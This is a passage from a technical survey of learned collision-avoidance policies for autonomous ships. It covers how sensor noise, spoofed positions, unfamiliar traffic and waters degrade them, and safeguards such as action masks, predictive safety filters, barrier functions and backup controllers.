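A ship approaching a harbour entrance at 6 knots takes 65 seconds to cover the last 200 metres, and a one-knot crosscurrent carries it 33 metres sideways in that time. To reach the entrance, the ship has to point its bow upstream of it, which a policy trained in still water has never had to do. The policy keeps turning the ship back towards the entrance as it drifts, so the ship's track bends downstream, towards one of the breakwaters.

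Wind has a similar effect, and a policy can learn to correct for it. One method that Wu and colleagues reviewed reduced heading error by 37.5% in simulations and field tests. It assumed that the wind changes gradually and left out waves, so a squall or a heavy swell would still be outside the conditions it was designed for.

Waves swing a ship's bow from side to side. A policy trained without waves may respond to each swing as if it were the start of a turn and order opposite rudder. A heavy ship responds so late that the correction can take effect during the next swing and add to it. Conventional autopilots filter out this motion before they calculate a rudder angle, and a designer can apply the same filter to a policy's inputs.

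Ice changes the task, because a policy trained to keep clear of every object has no acceptable heading in a field of loose floes. An officer on an ice-strengthened ship would slow down and push through the thin ones.

A heavier cargo changes how the ship turns. In the earlier Nomoto example, 10 degrees of rudder turned the ship about 20 degrees in the first minute. If extra cargo doubles the time constant $T$ to 40 seconds and leaves $K$ unchanged, the same rudder angle turns it only about 14 degrees. Once the rudder returns to the middle, the ship keeps turning for another 16 degrees instead of 9 or 10. A policy trained on the lighter ship would start its avoiding turn too late and then turn too far.

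Weed and barnacles on the hull make a ship slower at the same engine setting. In the crossing encounter from the first section, own ship could speed up to 12 knots and pass half a mile ahead of the target, although the rules discourage it. If a fouled hull reaches only 11 knots, the clearance falls to less than 0.3 miles.

Damage can be less serious if the vessel still has a way to steer. Batista and colleagues' catamaran coped with a weakened thruster because the policy could compensate with the other one. This wouldn't be possible on a merchant ship with one propeller and one rudder.

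### What sensor noise does to a policy

In *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships* (2024), Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris simulated a 175-metre container ship heading at about 20 knots for a fixed obstacle 200 metres across. The policy received distances from 41 beams of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and chose the rudder angle. In every training run the simulator added random errors to those distances, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical size of an error) of up to 5 metres.

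They trained one policy that also received the variance as an input and another that didn't. A policy failed if the ship strayed more than 12.7 metres from its path before detecting the obstacle, or came within 12.7 metres of the obstacle. The lidar is in the middle of the ship and 12.7 metres is half the ship's width, so the second kind of failure is roughly a collision.

| Noise variance (m²) | Typical error (m) | Closest distance, policy told the noise level (m) | Closest distance, policy not told (m) |
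|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.4 | 31.8 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 38.3 | 23.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 42.9 | 19.6 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 50.2 | 17.0 |
| 40 | 6.3 | 53.6 | 14.5 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 58.1 | 11.4 |

The policy that was given the noise level generally gave the obstacle more room as the noise grew. It stayed within both limits up to a variance of 58, 132% above the highest value in training. The other policy made much the same manoeuvre whatever the noise, and it came too close to the obstacle at a variance of 44, or 76% above the training maximum.

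These percentages overstate the margins, because variance grows with the square of the error. In metres, the typical error had risen from 5 to 7.6 in the first case and to 6.6 in the second, increases of 52% and 33%. But the percentages understate the difference between the two policies. The uninformed policy failed by hitting the obstacle, while the informed policy failed by straying 13 metres from its path in open water, a limit Lee and colleagues call stringent, and was still passing well clear of the obstacle.

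The informed policy depends on being given the correct noise figure. When the team gave it a false figure without changing the lidar data, the rudder angles typically changed by about 1.5 degrees. When they changed the real noise but not the figure, the angles changed by only about 0.4 to 0.5 degrees. A ship that enters fog while its software still reports a clear sensor would therefore make the smaller manoeuvre that suits clear weather.

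The simulation had one obstacle and no wind or waves, and its sensor errors were purely random. Random errors partly cancel out across many beams and over successive seconds, but the errors caused by a slightly crooked lidar or by echoes from heavy rain don't.

Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, tested a harsher and more realistic fault. A simulated 2-metre vessel crossed a 32-metre square among three to six other vessels. It tracked them with a Kalman filter, a standard program that combines each new measurement with a prediction and estimates its own error. For three seconds in every run, the variance of the measurements was 100 times the value used in the filter, and the data were two seconds old. Because of the delay alone, a vessel moving at one metre a second would appear 2 metres, a full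 hull length, behind its true position.

Five learned methods reached their goals in 76 to 91% of the runs. The team's own method did best. In training, it gives less weight to data from moments when the filter's error estimate was unreliable. Its lead over the second-best method, 91.4% against 86.1%, wasn't statistically significant. The second-best method's success rate also varied widely across five training runs that differed only in their random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.6 percentage points. A team that trains a single policy and finds it robust may therefore just have had a lucky training run.

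The rates don't separate collisions caused by the fault from those that would have happened anyway in such a crowded square. A classical planner isn't automatically safer either. The model predictive controller in the comparison succeeded in only 34% of runs, but it took about 0.3 seconds per decision in a simulation that advanced in 0.1-second steps, so a faster version might have done better.

A policy can perform well within its training range and deteriorate sharply beyond it. *DOBB* (2026) tested policies in 500 simulated scenarios with ten agents each. More position noise made only a modest difference within the range used in training. At a standard deviation of half a metre, which was outside that range, two baseline policies failed through collisions in 18.3% and 15.0% of cases. Describing neighbouring agents to the policy as oriented boxes reduced the collision rate to 12%, and the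 complete method kept it below 2%. Half a metre of position noise affects a ship differently from a small robot, so a ship designer would have to find the corresponding limit by testing well past the training range.

### False and missing positions

Navigation errors at sea can also be large and last for hours. Interference with satellite navigation includes jamming, which prevents a receiver from determining its position, and spoofing, which makes it report a false one. In March 2025, the heads of the IMO and the United Nations agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications jointly expressed grave concern that such interference was growing. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, the maritime data firm Windward estimated that it was affecting nearly a thousand ships a day in the Gulf and the Strait of Hormuz.

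A false position changes the geometry that the policy acts on. In the earlier crossing encounter, the two ships are on course to collide. If own ship's receiver places it one mile south of its true position while the target's AIS report is correct, the target appears one mile too far north relative to own ship. The calculated CPA becomes 0.7 miles instead of zero. The policy may then hold course because, according to its inputs, the ships will miss each other.

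Radar measures the distance between the ships directly and would still show a collision course. But a policy that receives both radar and AIS data may not have learned which to rely on when they conflict, because many simulators calculate both from the same true positions, so the two never disagree seriously in training. The target's AIS report can be wrong too, because its position comes from the target's own satellite receiver. In harbour, an error in the ship's own position also makes the policy misjudge where a charted breakwater is, so it steers around the wrong place.

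When a signal disappears completely, the software must still give the network a number. If it repeats the last position, a ship travelling at 10 knots will have moved 154 metres after half a minute. If it marks the target as out of range, the network can't distinguish a ship that has stopped broadcasting from open water. Designers should include these substitute values in training, along with an input that shows how old each measurement is.

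Deliberate manipulation of its inputs can make a learned policy choose badly wrong actions, even when a person would hardly notice the change.

### Traffic that doesn't follow the script

Simulated ships are much easier to predict than real ones. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the other vessels hold their course and speed whatever happens, and in Cui and colleagues' study, the moving obstacles follow fixed loops. A policy trained among such ships learns to do all the avoiding itself. When its ship is the stand-on vessel, it may then turn away just as the other ship turns to give way.

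A policy can also make the opposite error if the simulated ships always give way when they should. It can learn that holding its course is safe whenever it has priority, and may then carry on towards a fishing boat whose crew is busy with the nets and hasn't seen it.

Training several copies of a policy together produces traffic that reacts, but the copies adjust to one another and can develop conventions that nobody else shares. In a head-on meeting, for example, both ships turning to port is as safe as both turning to starboard. Rule 14 requires starboard, so a reward can penalise turning to port. But the rules don't specify how many miles away a give-way vessel should turn, or which of three ships should enter a narrow channel first.

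Suppose copies of a policy train together and learn to give way at one mile, because that has always worked between them. The officer of a stand-on vessel, who expects action at three miles, concludes that nobody on the other ship is keeping watch and acts, as Rule 17 allows. If that officer turns to port, which the rule advises against in a crossing, just as the policy finally turns to starboard, both ships head for the same water. What each ship did would have been safe if the other had behaved as expected.

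*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) shows that a policy can learn a great deal about another ship that no longer holds when that ship's control system changes. The researchers trained a policy to find encounters in which a ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system would collide. It succeeded in 68% of runs. When they changed the avoidance system, the same policy succeeded in 19 of 100 runs. The drop is probably larger than it would be for an ordinary policy, because provoking a collision means exploiting the particular weaknesses of one system.

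Meeting more ships than in training is itself a change in conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained their policy with three to six other vessels and tested it with up to ten, adding a separate program that corrected unsafe actions. With ten vessels, it succeeded in 82% of 200 runs. The ships were in a square 16 ship lengths across, or 2.8 kilometres for a 175-metre ship, so these encounters were far more crowded than most sea passages, though a busy fishing ground might come close.

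A fixed-length input can also leave out vessels in a fishing fleet. One method in the review by Wu and colleagues divides the surroundings into regions and includes only the nearest vessel in each, so most boats in a fleet of twenty are missing from the policy's observation. When the nearest boat drops astern, another with a different course replaces it in the observation, and a turn that was safe for the first may be wrong for the second. Small craft without AIS can also be missing if the radar doesn't detect them.

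### Unfamiliar waters

Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms' Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters*, trained PPO and three other algorithms on randomly generated obstacle courses. They then tested the policies in three simulated areas around the Trondheim Fjord in Norway, built from terrain data and recorded AIS traffic. Each test consisted of 100 runs.

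The first reward penalised both collisions and getting close to obstacles. PPO learned the task and did well in the three areas. With the other algorithms, ships stopped in front of the first obstacle, never left the starting point or wandered. These ships had near-perfect collision scores because they hardly ever got near their destinations.

The team then removed the penalty for closeness and cut the collision penalty to a tenth. In the training environment, two of the other algorithms went from almost no progress along the route to completing averages of 84% and 90% of it. But in the unfamiliar area with many small islands, all the algorithms did much worse, including PPO, which had managed that area with the first reward.

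Larsen and colleagues traced this mainly to how the program compressed the sensor data. The simulated ship had 180 range beams with a range of 1.5 kilometres. The program grouped the beams into nine sectors and, for each sector, gave the policy only the distance the ship could travel before obstacles blocked it. The training obstacles averaged 300 metres in radius, but some of the real islands were only 30 to 50 metres across.

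As a rough calculation, suppose the sectors are 40 degrees wide and the ship needs a gap of 50 metres. An obstacle 600 metres across, in the middle of a sector, leaves no such gap once the ship is within about 960 metres. An island 50 metres across blocks the sector only from about 200 metres. Until the sector is blocked, the policy's input shows clear water to the limit of the sensor. At 10 metres a second, the top speed in the study, the policy therefore has more than a minute and a half to react to the large obstacle and about 20 seconds to react to the island.

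An island could also vanish again when it lay on the border between two sectors. The policies had no memory, so they behaved as if it had never been there. Larsen and colleagues think the penalty for closeness most likely hid this flaw by teaching PPO to keep well away from everything. Retraining with small islands would test this directly. A team that removes a reward term because training results improve should repeat its tests in places the policy hasn't seen.

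Familiar waters can also change. *Robust ASV Navigation Through Ground to Water Cross-Domain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the example of a falling tide that exposes obstacles a boat hasn't encountered before. The problem is worse for policies that depend on a particular layout. According to Wu and colleagues, one method in their review needs retraining whenever the obstacles move.

### Detecting a shift

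The simplest monitor compares the policy's current inputs with those in training. One common novelty score is

$$D^2 = (\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x} - \boldsymbol{\mu})$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the current observation, $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average observation in training, and $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes how the training observations vary together. The score is high if the ship meets a speed, a distance or a combination of the two that was rare in training.

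A novelty score can't detect what the observation leaves out. Müller and colleagues' policy has no input for visibility, so the score would stay the same when the ship entered fog. The score also misses a false position that looks ordinary, such as a target shown at 3 miles when the true distance is 2.

Another approach is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights and compare their outputs. The outputs tend to be similar in situations that training covered well and to differ elsewhere. If one network recommends turning 20 degrees to starboard and another holding course, the situation is probably unfamiliar. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, such measures describe the learned policy's uncertainty and don't check whether the position estimates it receives are reliable. Five networks given the same false position may all recommend the same wrong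 heading. They can also share an error because they all trained in the same simulator.

A single network's confidence is even less informative. Cui and colleagues' policy chooses among 18 headings. A network of this type typically gives each option a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. A value of 97% for one heading means that the network ranks it far above the other 17, not that it has a 97% chance of being safe. None of the options marks a situation as unfamiliar. Training adjusts the network's weights to suit the situations that occur in training. In any other situation, the network still calculates an answer in the same way, and nothing in the calculation makes that answer less certain.

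### Comparing predicted and actual motion

A monitor can also predict where the ship should be in a few seconds and compare the prediction with the measurements. If the prediction is $\hat{z}$, the measurement is $z$ and the expected error is $s$, the monitor calculates

$$q = \frac{(z - \hat{z})^2}{s^2}$$

When the expected error is right, $q$ averages about 1. In the fault that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the measurement variance was 100 times the assumed value, so $q$ would rise far above 1 and a monitor would detect the fault within a few measurements. A constant sensor error is harder to detect because the predictions start from earlier readings of the same sensor, so they contain the same error and $q$ stays small. The monitor then needs an independent source, such as a radar bearing to a charted lighthouse.

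This check can detect changes in the ship only when the ship does something that reveals them. In the Nomoto example, the light and the heavy ship differ by only half a degree ten seconds after the rudder moves, and by 6 degrees after a minute. On a straight course they don't differ at all. A ship could therefore sail for days with the wrong loading in its software and show the first clear sign of it during a turn to avoid a collision. A test turn in open water soon after leaving port, with the day's cargo on board, would reveal the difference earlier.

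Every monitor needs a threshold, which determines how often it raises false alarms and misses real shifts. A monitor that checks once a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a thousand will raise about 86 a day. If a serious shift occurs once a month, the crew will see some 2,600 false alarms for each real one and will soon stop taking them seriously. Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the number of false alarms but delays the warning. It also helps less than it would if the checks were independent, because one rough wave can disturb many successive checks.

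Lee and colleagues measured how a policy behaves under noise, but not how reliably a monitor would recognise that noise. A buyer should ask for false-alarm and miss rates measured on recorded voyages, with separate figures for each kind of shift. A single average could hide the fact that a monitor detects every lost signal but misses most false ones.

Even a correct alarm may not identify the cause. A ship that appears to drift to the right of its planned track may be in a current, its rudder may be damaged, or its receiver may be reporting a false position. The right response depends on the cause. Steering left corrects for a current, but if the position is false, it takes the ship off its planned track. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown cause from observed data to future research.

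### Adapting under way

The adaptive policy in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* keeps its weights fixed and estimates the vessel's behaviour from its recent movements. Such a policy can adjust within seconds, and engineers can test it on many simulated hulls before departure. But it attributes every unexpected measurement to one of the variations in its training. If only the hull varied in training, the policy may treat a faulty position sensor as an unusual hull and steer accordingly.

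Updating a policy's weights at sea would in principle let it learn about conditions that nobody foresaw. Wu and colleagues list continuous improvement from stored experience as an advantage of reinforcement learning. On a working ship it is also a serious risk, because each update leaves the ship with an untested policy.

Ordinary voyages are poor training data for avoiding collisions. Suppose a policy turns early for every crossing ship and loses a little progress each time. After a month without a collision, its recent data includes the lost progress but no examples of the collisions that early turns prevent. Further training on that data rewards turning slightly later, and the results keep improving until a turn comes too late to avoid a collision.

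Retraining a policy for new conditions can also make it perform worse in the old ones. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* reports that retraining raised the policy's success rate against the changed avoidance system from 19% to 55%, while its success rate against the original system fell from 68% to 55%. Each figure comes from about 100 runs, so chance could explain part of that drop. A ship's owner would still want to repeat the old tests after every update.

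Faulty sensors are another danger, because a policy that learns from their data adapts to the fault. The weighting that Zhang and colleagues use could limit this, because it reduces the influence of data from moments when the position estimates were unreliable. However, all the learning in their study took place in simulation, where the real errors can be calculated from the true positions. A ship at sea has only its sensors to estimate positions, so it can't calculate the errors this way.

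Wibowo and colleagues compare adaptive methods using a single score that combines several measurements, including performance before and after a shift in conditions and the time needed to recover. They report the immediate loss of performance separately. That loss matters most for a ship near land, because a policy that takes five minutes to recover fully can't help a ship that is 58 seconds from a breakwater.

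For most ships, it is safer to record unfamiliar situations at sea, retrain the policy ashore, and install the new version only after it has passed both the old tests and new ones. That can take weeks, and until then the ship must handle the new conditions with the old policy.

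## Limiting what the policy may do on board

A policy may still have unknown weaknesses when it is deployed, so designers add run-time safeguards, which are separate mechanisms that check, restrict or replace its actions while the ship is under way. For example, a policy might otherwise turn to port across the bow of a ferry. Action masking removes that turn from the options before the policy chooses. A predictive safety filter lets the policy choose, then replaces the command with the most similar one that keeps the ship clear in a short simulation. A switching architecture switches to a simpler controller until the danger has passed.

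Each method needs a prediction of what the ship and nearby ships will do next, and most of the failures below come from errors in that prediction.

### Sim2Sea's mask, step by step

Cui and colleagues tried a system called Sim2Sea on a 17-ton vessel. Its policy chooses among 18 headings about 20 degrees apart. Before each choice, a program goes through the headings one by one.

1. It converts the heading into a velocity, using the ship's speed.
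2. It checks whether that velocity lies inside the velocity obstacle of any nearby ship or other round object. If so, it calculates the time to collision and removes the heading if that time is shorter than a set horizon, for example five control steps.
3. It draws a straight line from the ship to the point it would reach within the horizon. It removes the heading if the line crosses a coast or breakwater, or passes too close to one.

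The program then recalculates the policy's probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a_i) = \frac{m_i\, e^{z_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the network's score for heading $i$, and $m_i$ is 0 for a removed heading and 1 for any other. If the network gave probabilities of 60% to north, 30% to 020 degrees and 10% to 040 degrees, removing north would raise 020 to 75% and 040 to 25%.

The time limit in the second step keeps the mask from removing too many actions. In the crossing encounter from the first section, own ship's velocity is inside the velocity obstacle 24 minutes before the collision, when nothing needs to be ruled out yet. With a five-step horizon and one decision a second, as in the trial, the mask has no effect until five seconds before impact, and a ship at 10 knots covers 26 metres in that time.

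The mask tests each heading as if the ship were already moving along it in a straight line. Five seconds would be enough if the ship could change direction instantly, but the ship in the earlier Nomoto example turns by less than half a degree in the first five seconds after its rudder moves. Even a small vessel with water jets, which turns much faster, can hit a breakwater while turning onto a heading that the mask allowed.

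In the trial, the version of the policy without past observations collided with a virtual breakwater even though it used the same mask. Cui and colleagues conclude that the mask gives only partial protection because it assumes straight-line motion, which doesn't match the vessel's real dynamics.

A longer horizon would remove dangerous headings earlier, but it would also remove many harmless ones. At 10 knots, a one-minute horizon extends 309 metres, and inside a harbour nearly every line of that length crosses a wall. If the program removes all 18 headings, the formula divides by zero, and the published algorithm has no rule for that case. Slowing down would often be the right response, but the policy chooses only headings.

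The mask is still useful, particularly in training, where it roughly halved the number of training steps the policy needed. On the simulated port map, the trained policy averaged 0.70 unsafe headings per decision, compared with 1.24 for the velocity-obstacle planner. So the policy learned to keep away from places where the mask would intervene. But the mask doesn't make the policy follow the COLREGs, because a turn to port in a head-on meeting passes all three of the mask's steps if the other ship is far enough away.

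### A mask that includes the traffic rules

Krasowski and Althoff also use masking to enforce the rules. Their program tracks the encounter with a state machine, a list of situations with fixed conditions for moving from one to another.

| State | Actions the policy may choose |
|---|---|
| No rule applies | Any regular action |
| Stand-on vessel | Only to keep course and speed |
| Giving way in a crossing, head-on or overtaking encounter (three states) | Only actions that begin a verified manoeuvre |
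| Emergency | None; a separate controller steers |

The program enters one of the encounter states when the two ships are on a collision course. Once own ship has begun to give way under one rule, the other give-way rules don't apply until the risk of collision is over, so the program can't reclassify a crossing as an overtaking encounter halfway through the turn. An emergency takes priority over everything else.

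The policy's seven accelerations and seven turning rates combine to give 49 regular actions. The paper also gives 49 as the total including the emergency action, so one of the two counts must be off by one.

If own ship has to give way, the program searches for manoeuvres like this:

1. It starts with turns that change the heading by at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds, to starboard in a crossing or head-on encounter. Two of the three starboard turning rates are fast enough. They turn the ship by about 27 and 41 degrees.
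2. It simulates own ship making the turn while the target keeps its course and speed. It accepts the manoeuvre if the ships stay clear of each other throughout and are no longer on a collision course at the end. For this test it enlarges the target by a safety margin of two ship lengths.
3. If the manoeuvre fails, the program adds another 40 seconds. The ship either continues the turn or straightens out, keeping its speed or accelerating.
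4. The search ends as soon as a manoeuvre of the current length succeeds, or after 200 seconds without success.

The policy then picks one of the accepted manoeuvres and must follow it for at least 40 seconds. In the crossing encounter, if own ship starts the 27-degree turn seven minutes before the ships would collide, they pass about 690 metres apart, nearly four times the length of the 175-metre ship in the study. The first step would reject a series of 5-degree turns.

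The emergency controller, which isn't learned, takes over when the three-minute check described earlier detects an emergency, and uses one of the three programmed responses. Its acceleration limit is five times the policy's. It returns control to the policy only when the other ship is behind, moving away and more than two ship lengths distant, so that control doesn't switch back and forth every few seconds.

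The paper's main theorem shows, state by state, that every action the mask permits complies with the formalised rules. It doesn't prove that the ships can't collide, and it assumes that the search finds a manoeuvre whenever own ship has to give way. Krasowski and Althoff had to tune the time limits and thresholds by hand so that the rules could be satisfied, and they leave a proof that this is always possible to future work.

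### Results with and without verification

They trained three kinds of policy with PPO, ten copies of each. The baseline learned about other ships only through a penalty for collisions. The rule-reward policy also had the risk penalty discussed earlier. The safe policy had the same reward as the rule-reward policy but trained with the mask. They tested all three kinds on 600 hand-built encounters not used in training and on 49 critical encounters from a month of AIS data off the US coast, where own ship replaced one of the two recorded ships. They tested the baseline and rule-reward policies both without the mask and with it added after training.

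| Policy | Mask in testing | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run | Steps under emergency control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hand-built encounters* | | | | | |
| Baseline | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | – |
| Rule-reward | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | – |
| Baseline | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 10.1% |
| Rule-reward | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 10.0% |
| Safe | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 6.2% |
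| *Encounters from AIS data* | | | | | |
| Baseline | No | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 | – |
| Rule-reward | No | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 | – |
| Baseline | Yes | 78.3% | 0% | 0 | 2.4% |
| Rule-reward | Yes | 82.4% | 0% | 0 | 1.8% |
| Safe | Yes | 78.2% | 0% | 0 | 3.0% |

A give-way encounter handled wrongly counts as one violation, but a stand-on vessel's failure to hold its course counts again at every ten-second step. One long failure to hold course can therefore add more to the average than several failures to give way.

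In the hand-built encounters, adding the mask after training prevented every collision but roughly halved the share of runs that reached the goal. The policies had trained with every action available, and the mask took them into situations that had come up rarely or never in training. The safe policy, which had trained with the restrictions, reached its goal about as often as the unmasked baseline, although its runs took 14% longer. A team that intends to use a mask at sea should therefore train with it.

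The AIS results are less clear. With the mask on, the three policies' success rates don't differ significantly. The collision rate of 0.41% is two collisions in 490 runs, so the drop to zero is weak evidence by itself. Krasowski and Althoff think the recorded encounters were less critical than the ones they built. The recorded ships also followed their original tracks whatever own ship did.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

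The guarantee assumes a single target ship on the open sea. With a second ship nearby, a manoeuvre that keeps clear of the first can lead into the path of the second, because the search simulates only the first. The duties towards the two ships may also conflict. Near land, a verified turn to starboard can run the ship onto a shoal. A harbour needs a mask that checks for both land and traffic duties, but Sim2Sea's omits traffic duties and Krasowski and Althoff's omits land.

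The simulated ship also reaches any permitted turning rate instantly. With the 20-second lag from the Nomoto example, the slower of the two accepted turns changes the heading by about 16 degrees in the first 40 seconds instead of 27. The rule requires 20 degrees, so an action certified by the theorem would break the rule on the real ship. Wind and current add further errors.

The program also treats the target's position, course and speed as exact. If a small error in the target's heading makes a head-on meeting look like a crossing in which own ship stands on, the mask allows only holding course. A mask is worse than a reward in this respect because it can remove the correct action, whereas a policy without a mask might still have turned.

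Finally, the search assumes that the target holds its course and speed while own ship gives way. If the target turns, the accepted manoeuvre may no longer be safe, and the ship then depends on the emergency check. That check covers any movement by the target within assumed limits of 10 metres a second for speed and 0.045 metres per second squared for acceleration. A ship at 10 knots that turned as sharply as own ship may in an emergency would accelerate at more than three times that limit. After 40 seconds, its centre would be about 80 metres outside the predicted area. The limits have to suit the most agile vessel in the region. If that were a pilot boat, they would be far wider, and the emergency controller would take over much more often.

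### Correcting the action afterwards

A mask needs a short list of actions that a program can check one at a time. Many policies instead output a thrust and a turning force, which can take any value. A predictive safety filter works with these. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* describes one for a simulated 1:70 model of a supply ship, steered by a policy trained with PPO. At each step a solver plans a sequence of commands $\mathbf{u}_0, \dots, \mathbf{u}_{N-1}$ that minimises

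$$\|\mathbf{u}_0 - \mathbf{u}_L\|_W^2$$

where $\mathbf{u}_L$ is the policy's command and $W$ sets how much each kind of change counts. The plan must keep the ship at least 5 metres from every obstacle for the next 25 seconds. The ship carries out $\mathbf{u}_0$, and the solver starts again. If the policy's command is safe, the solver returns it unchanged. The weights make changes of thrust expensive compared with changes of turning force, so the ship tends to steer around obstacles instead of slowing down.

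A plan that is safe for 25 seconds could still end just in front of a quay at full speed. The filter therefore requires each plan to end with extra clearance and at velocities from which the ship can remain near its final position. The researchers' proof that it can remain there covers only a simplified, linear model of the ship's motion. When no plan satisfies all the safety limits, the solver may break them with a large penalty, so it can always return a command, but that command may be unsafe.

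In three sets of 100 random scenarios, the policy alone avoided collisions in 98, 96 and 95 runs. With the filter, it avoided them in all 300. The next tests used the simulated areas around the Trondheim Fjord, with ship tracks from AIS. On the fjord crossing, 17% of runs ended in a collision without the filter, and none did with it. Across all three areas, 3 of the 300 runs with the filter ended in a collision. In one of them, a target ship that should have passed safely ahead turned towards own ship at close range, contrary to the filter's assumption that it would keep going straight.

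The comparison somewhat favors the filtered policy, because the unfiltered policy received only lidar distances, while the filter also received the position and velocity of every other ship. When the researchers gave the filter only lidar data, it failed to prevent some collisions with moving ships during training.

The solver needed less than 10 milliseconds on average, so computing time was not a problem. Lost progress was a bigger drawback. In one run, the ship apparently tried to pass ahead of a crossing vessel, got stuck sailing parallel to it, and ended up several hundred metres off its route. Among small islands, the required clearance sometimes blocked every way forward, so the ship would have had to turn back, which the policy had rarely needed to do in training.

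The filter also acts late because it changes the policy's command as little as possible. It doesn't intervene until the last step at which a correction can still prevent a collision. The COLREGs require early action that other ships can easily see, so a ship can satisfy the filter at every step and still break Rule 16. *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat* (2026), which develops a similar filter, leaves the traffic rules to future work.

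Results from a model this small also don't apply directly to a full-size ship. By the usual scaling for ship models, 25 seconds at 1:70 corresponds to about three and a half minutes at full size, and 5 metres of clearance to 350 metres. A target ship is much more likely to turn within three and a half minutes than within 25 seconds.

### A cheaper correction: the barrier function

A control barrier function avoids planning ahead by limiting how quickly the ship may approach danger. Paine, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*, define $h = d^2 - r^2$, where $d$ is the distance to another vessel and $r$ is the safety radius. The filter picks the command closest to the original one that satisfies

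$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Take $r = 50$ metres and let $\alpha$ multiply $h$ by 0.1 per second. At 200 metres the vessels may close at up to 9.4 metres a second, at 100 metres at 3.8, and at 50 metres not at all.

Paine and colleagues assume that the other vessel does the worst it can. If it could approach at 2 metres a second, own vessel may close at only 1.8 metres a second at a distance of 100 metres, instead of 3.8. At 60 metres, own vessel has to move away. The method therefore requires that own vessel can move at least as fast as the other vessel, which may be true of two small craft but not of a loaded tanker and a speedboat. Their model also ignores the delay before a command takes effect.

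They tested the filter on the water with three uncrewed vessels and one boat driven by a person. The controllers it filtered were conventional, so the trials support the filter but not learned policies. In simulations, they compared the filter with a program that follows the COLREGs, and combining the two gave the best safety and efficiency. This is consistent with the filter's weakness of correcting late, since following the rules produces early, visible turns and the filter can step in when another vessel ignores them.

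### Switching to a simpler controller

In a switching architecture, a monitor checks whether the ship could still reach safety under a backup controller. If it couldn't, the backup takes over instead of repairing the policy's command. Engineers can treat the policy as untrusted and verify only the monitor and the backup, which can be short programs.

Deciding when to switch to the backup is difficult. The cargo vessel in the earlier example needs 150 metres to turn clear of an obstacle. If the monitor takes 2 seconds to confirm the danger and the steering gear takes another 5 to respond, the ship covers 36 metres at 10 knots before it begins to turn, so the backup has to take over at least 186 metres from the obstacle. This hardly matters on the open sea. In a harbour basin 300 metres across, however, the ship is nearly always within 186 metres of something, so the backup would steer most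 of the time and the learned policy would contribute little.

The backup also has to be better than the policy in the situations where it takes over, which are the hardest ones.

### Choosing and combining safeguards

Masking suits policies that choose a heading or a manoeuvre from a list, especially when the limits come from traffic rules. A predictive filter suits continuous commands if the team has a good model of the ship and a computer that can run the solver in time. Switching makes sense when a trusted controller already exists, such as an autopilot that can hold the ship's position. Masking and predictive filters also need a backup controller, because a mask can rule out every action and a solver can fail.

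Combining safeguards adds less protection if they use the same inputs. If the satellite receiver gives a false position, the mask, the filter and the backup can all allow the same course towards the rocks. A monitor that uses only radar is less accurate in good conditions, but the false position would not affect it. The alarms for unfamiliar conditions described in the previous section can also trigger a switch to the backup.

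A team should also test how the policy behaves when a safeguard fails. The filter study trained policies with the filter on and tested them with it off, in 100 scenarios with fixed obstacles. A policy trained with no penalty for getting close to obstacles or for needing correction avoided collisions in only 23% of the scenarios. The filter had always prevented crashes in training, so the policy had no incentive to learn to avoid them. The share rose to 94% with a penalty for each correction and to 99% with a penalty for collision risk. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) also includes a safety-violation term in the reward when its filter intervenes.

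### Constrained training

Another approach is to make the policy itself safer during training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the algorithm maximises the expected reward subject to a limit on the expected cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward, $c_t$ measures rule violations, for example as 1 for every broken rule, and $b$ is the limit. A common method subtracts $\lambda c_t$ from the reward, raising $\lambda$ while the policy exceeds the limit and lowering $\lambda$ when the policy is well within it. The team then has to choose an acceptable number of violations, which owners and authorities can discuss more easily than a penalty of 3 points.

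The limit applies to an average over the training scenarios. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that it allows one violation per 100 voyages and that one voyage in 100 goes to a port with an awkward entrance. A policy that breaks the rules once on every voyage to that port, and never elsewhere, meets the limit exactly. The master of a ship bound for that port therefore can't rely on the average, which also holds only if real traffic resembles the simulator's.

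Krasowski and Althoff trained their rule-reward policy with a fixed-weight penalty, so this was not constrained training in this sense. The penalty barely reduced collisions in the hand-built encounters, while the mask prevented them all, which shows how little effect a softer approach can have. Constrained training is more useful as a complement to a safeguard, because it leaves the safeguard fewer dangerous actions to correct.

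### Where can a ship go when everything else fails?

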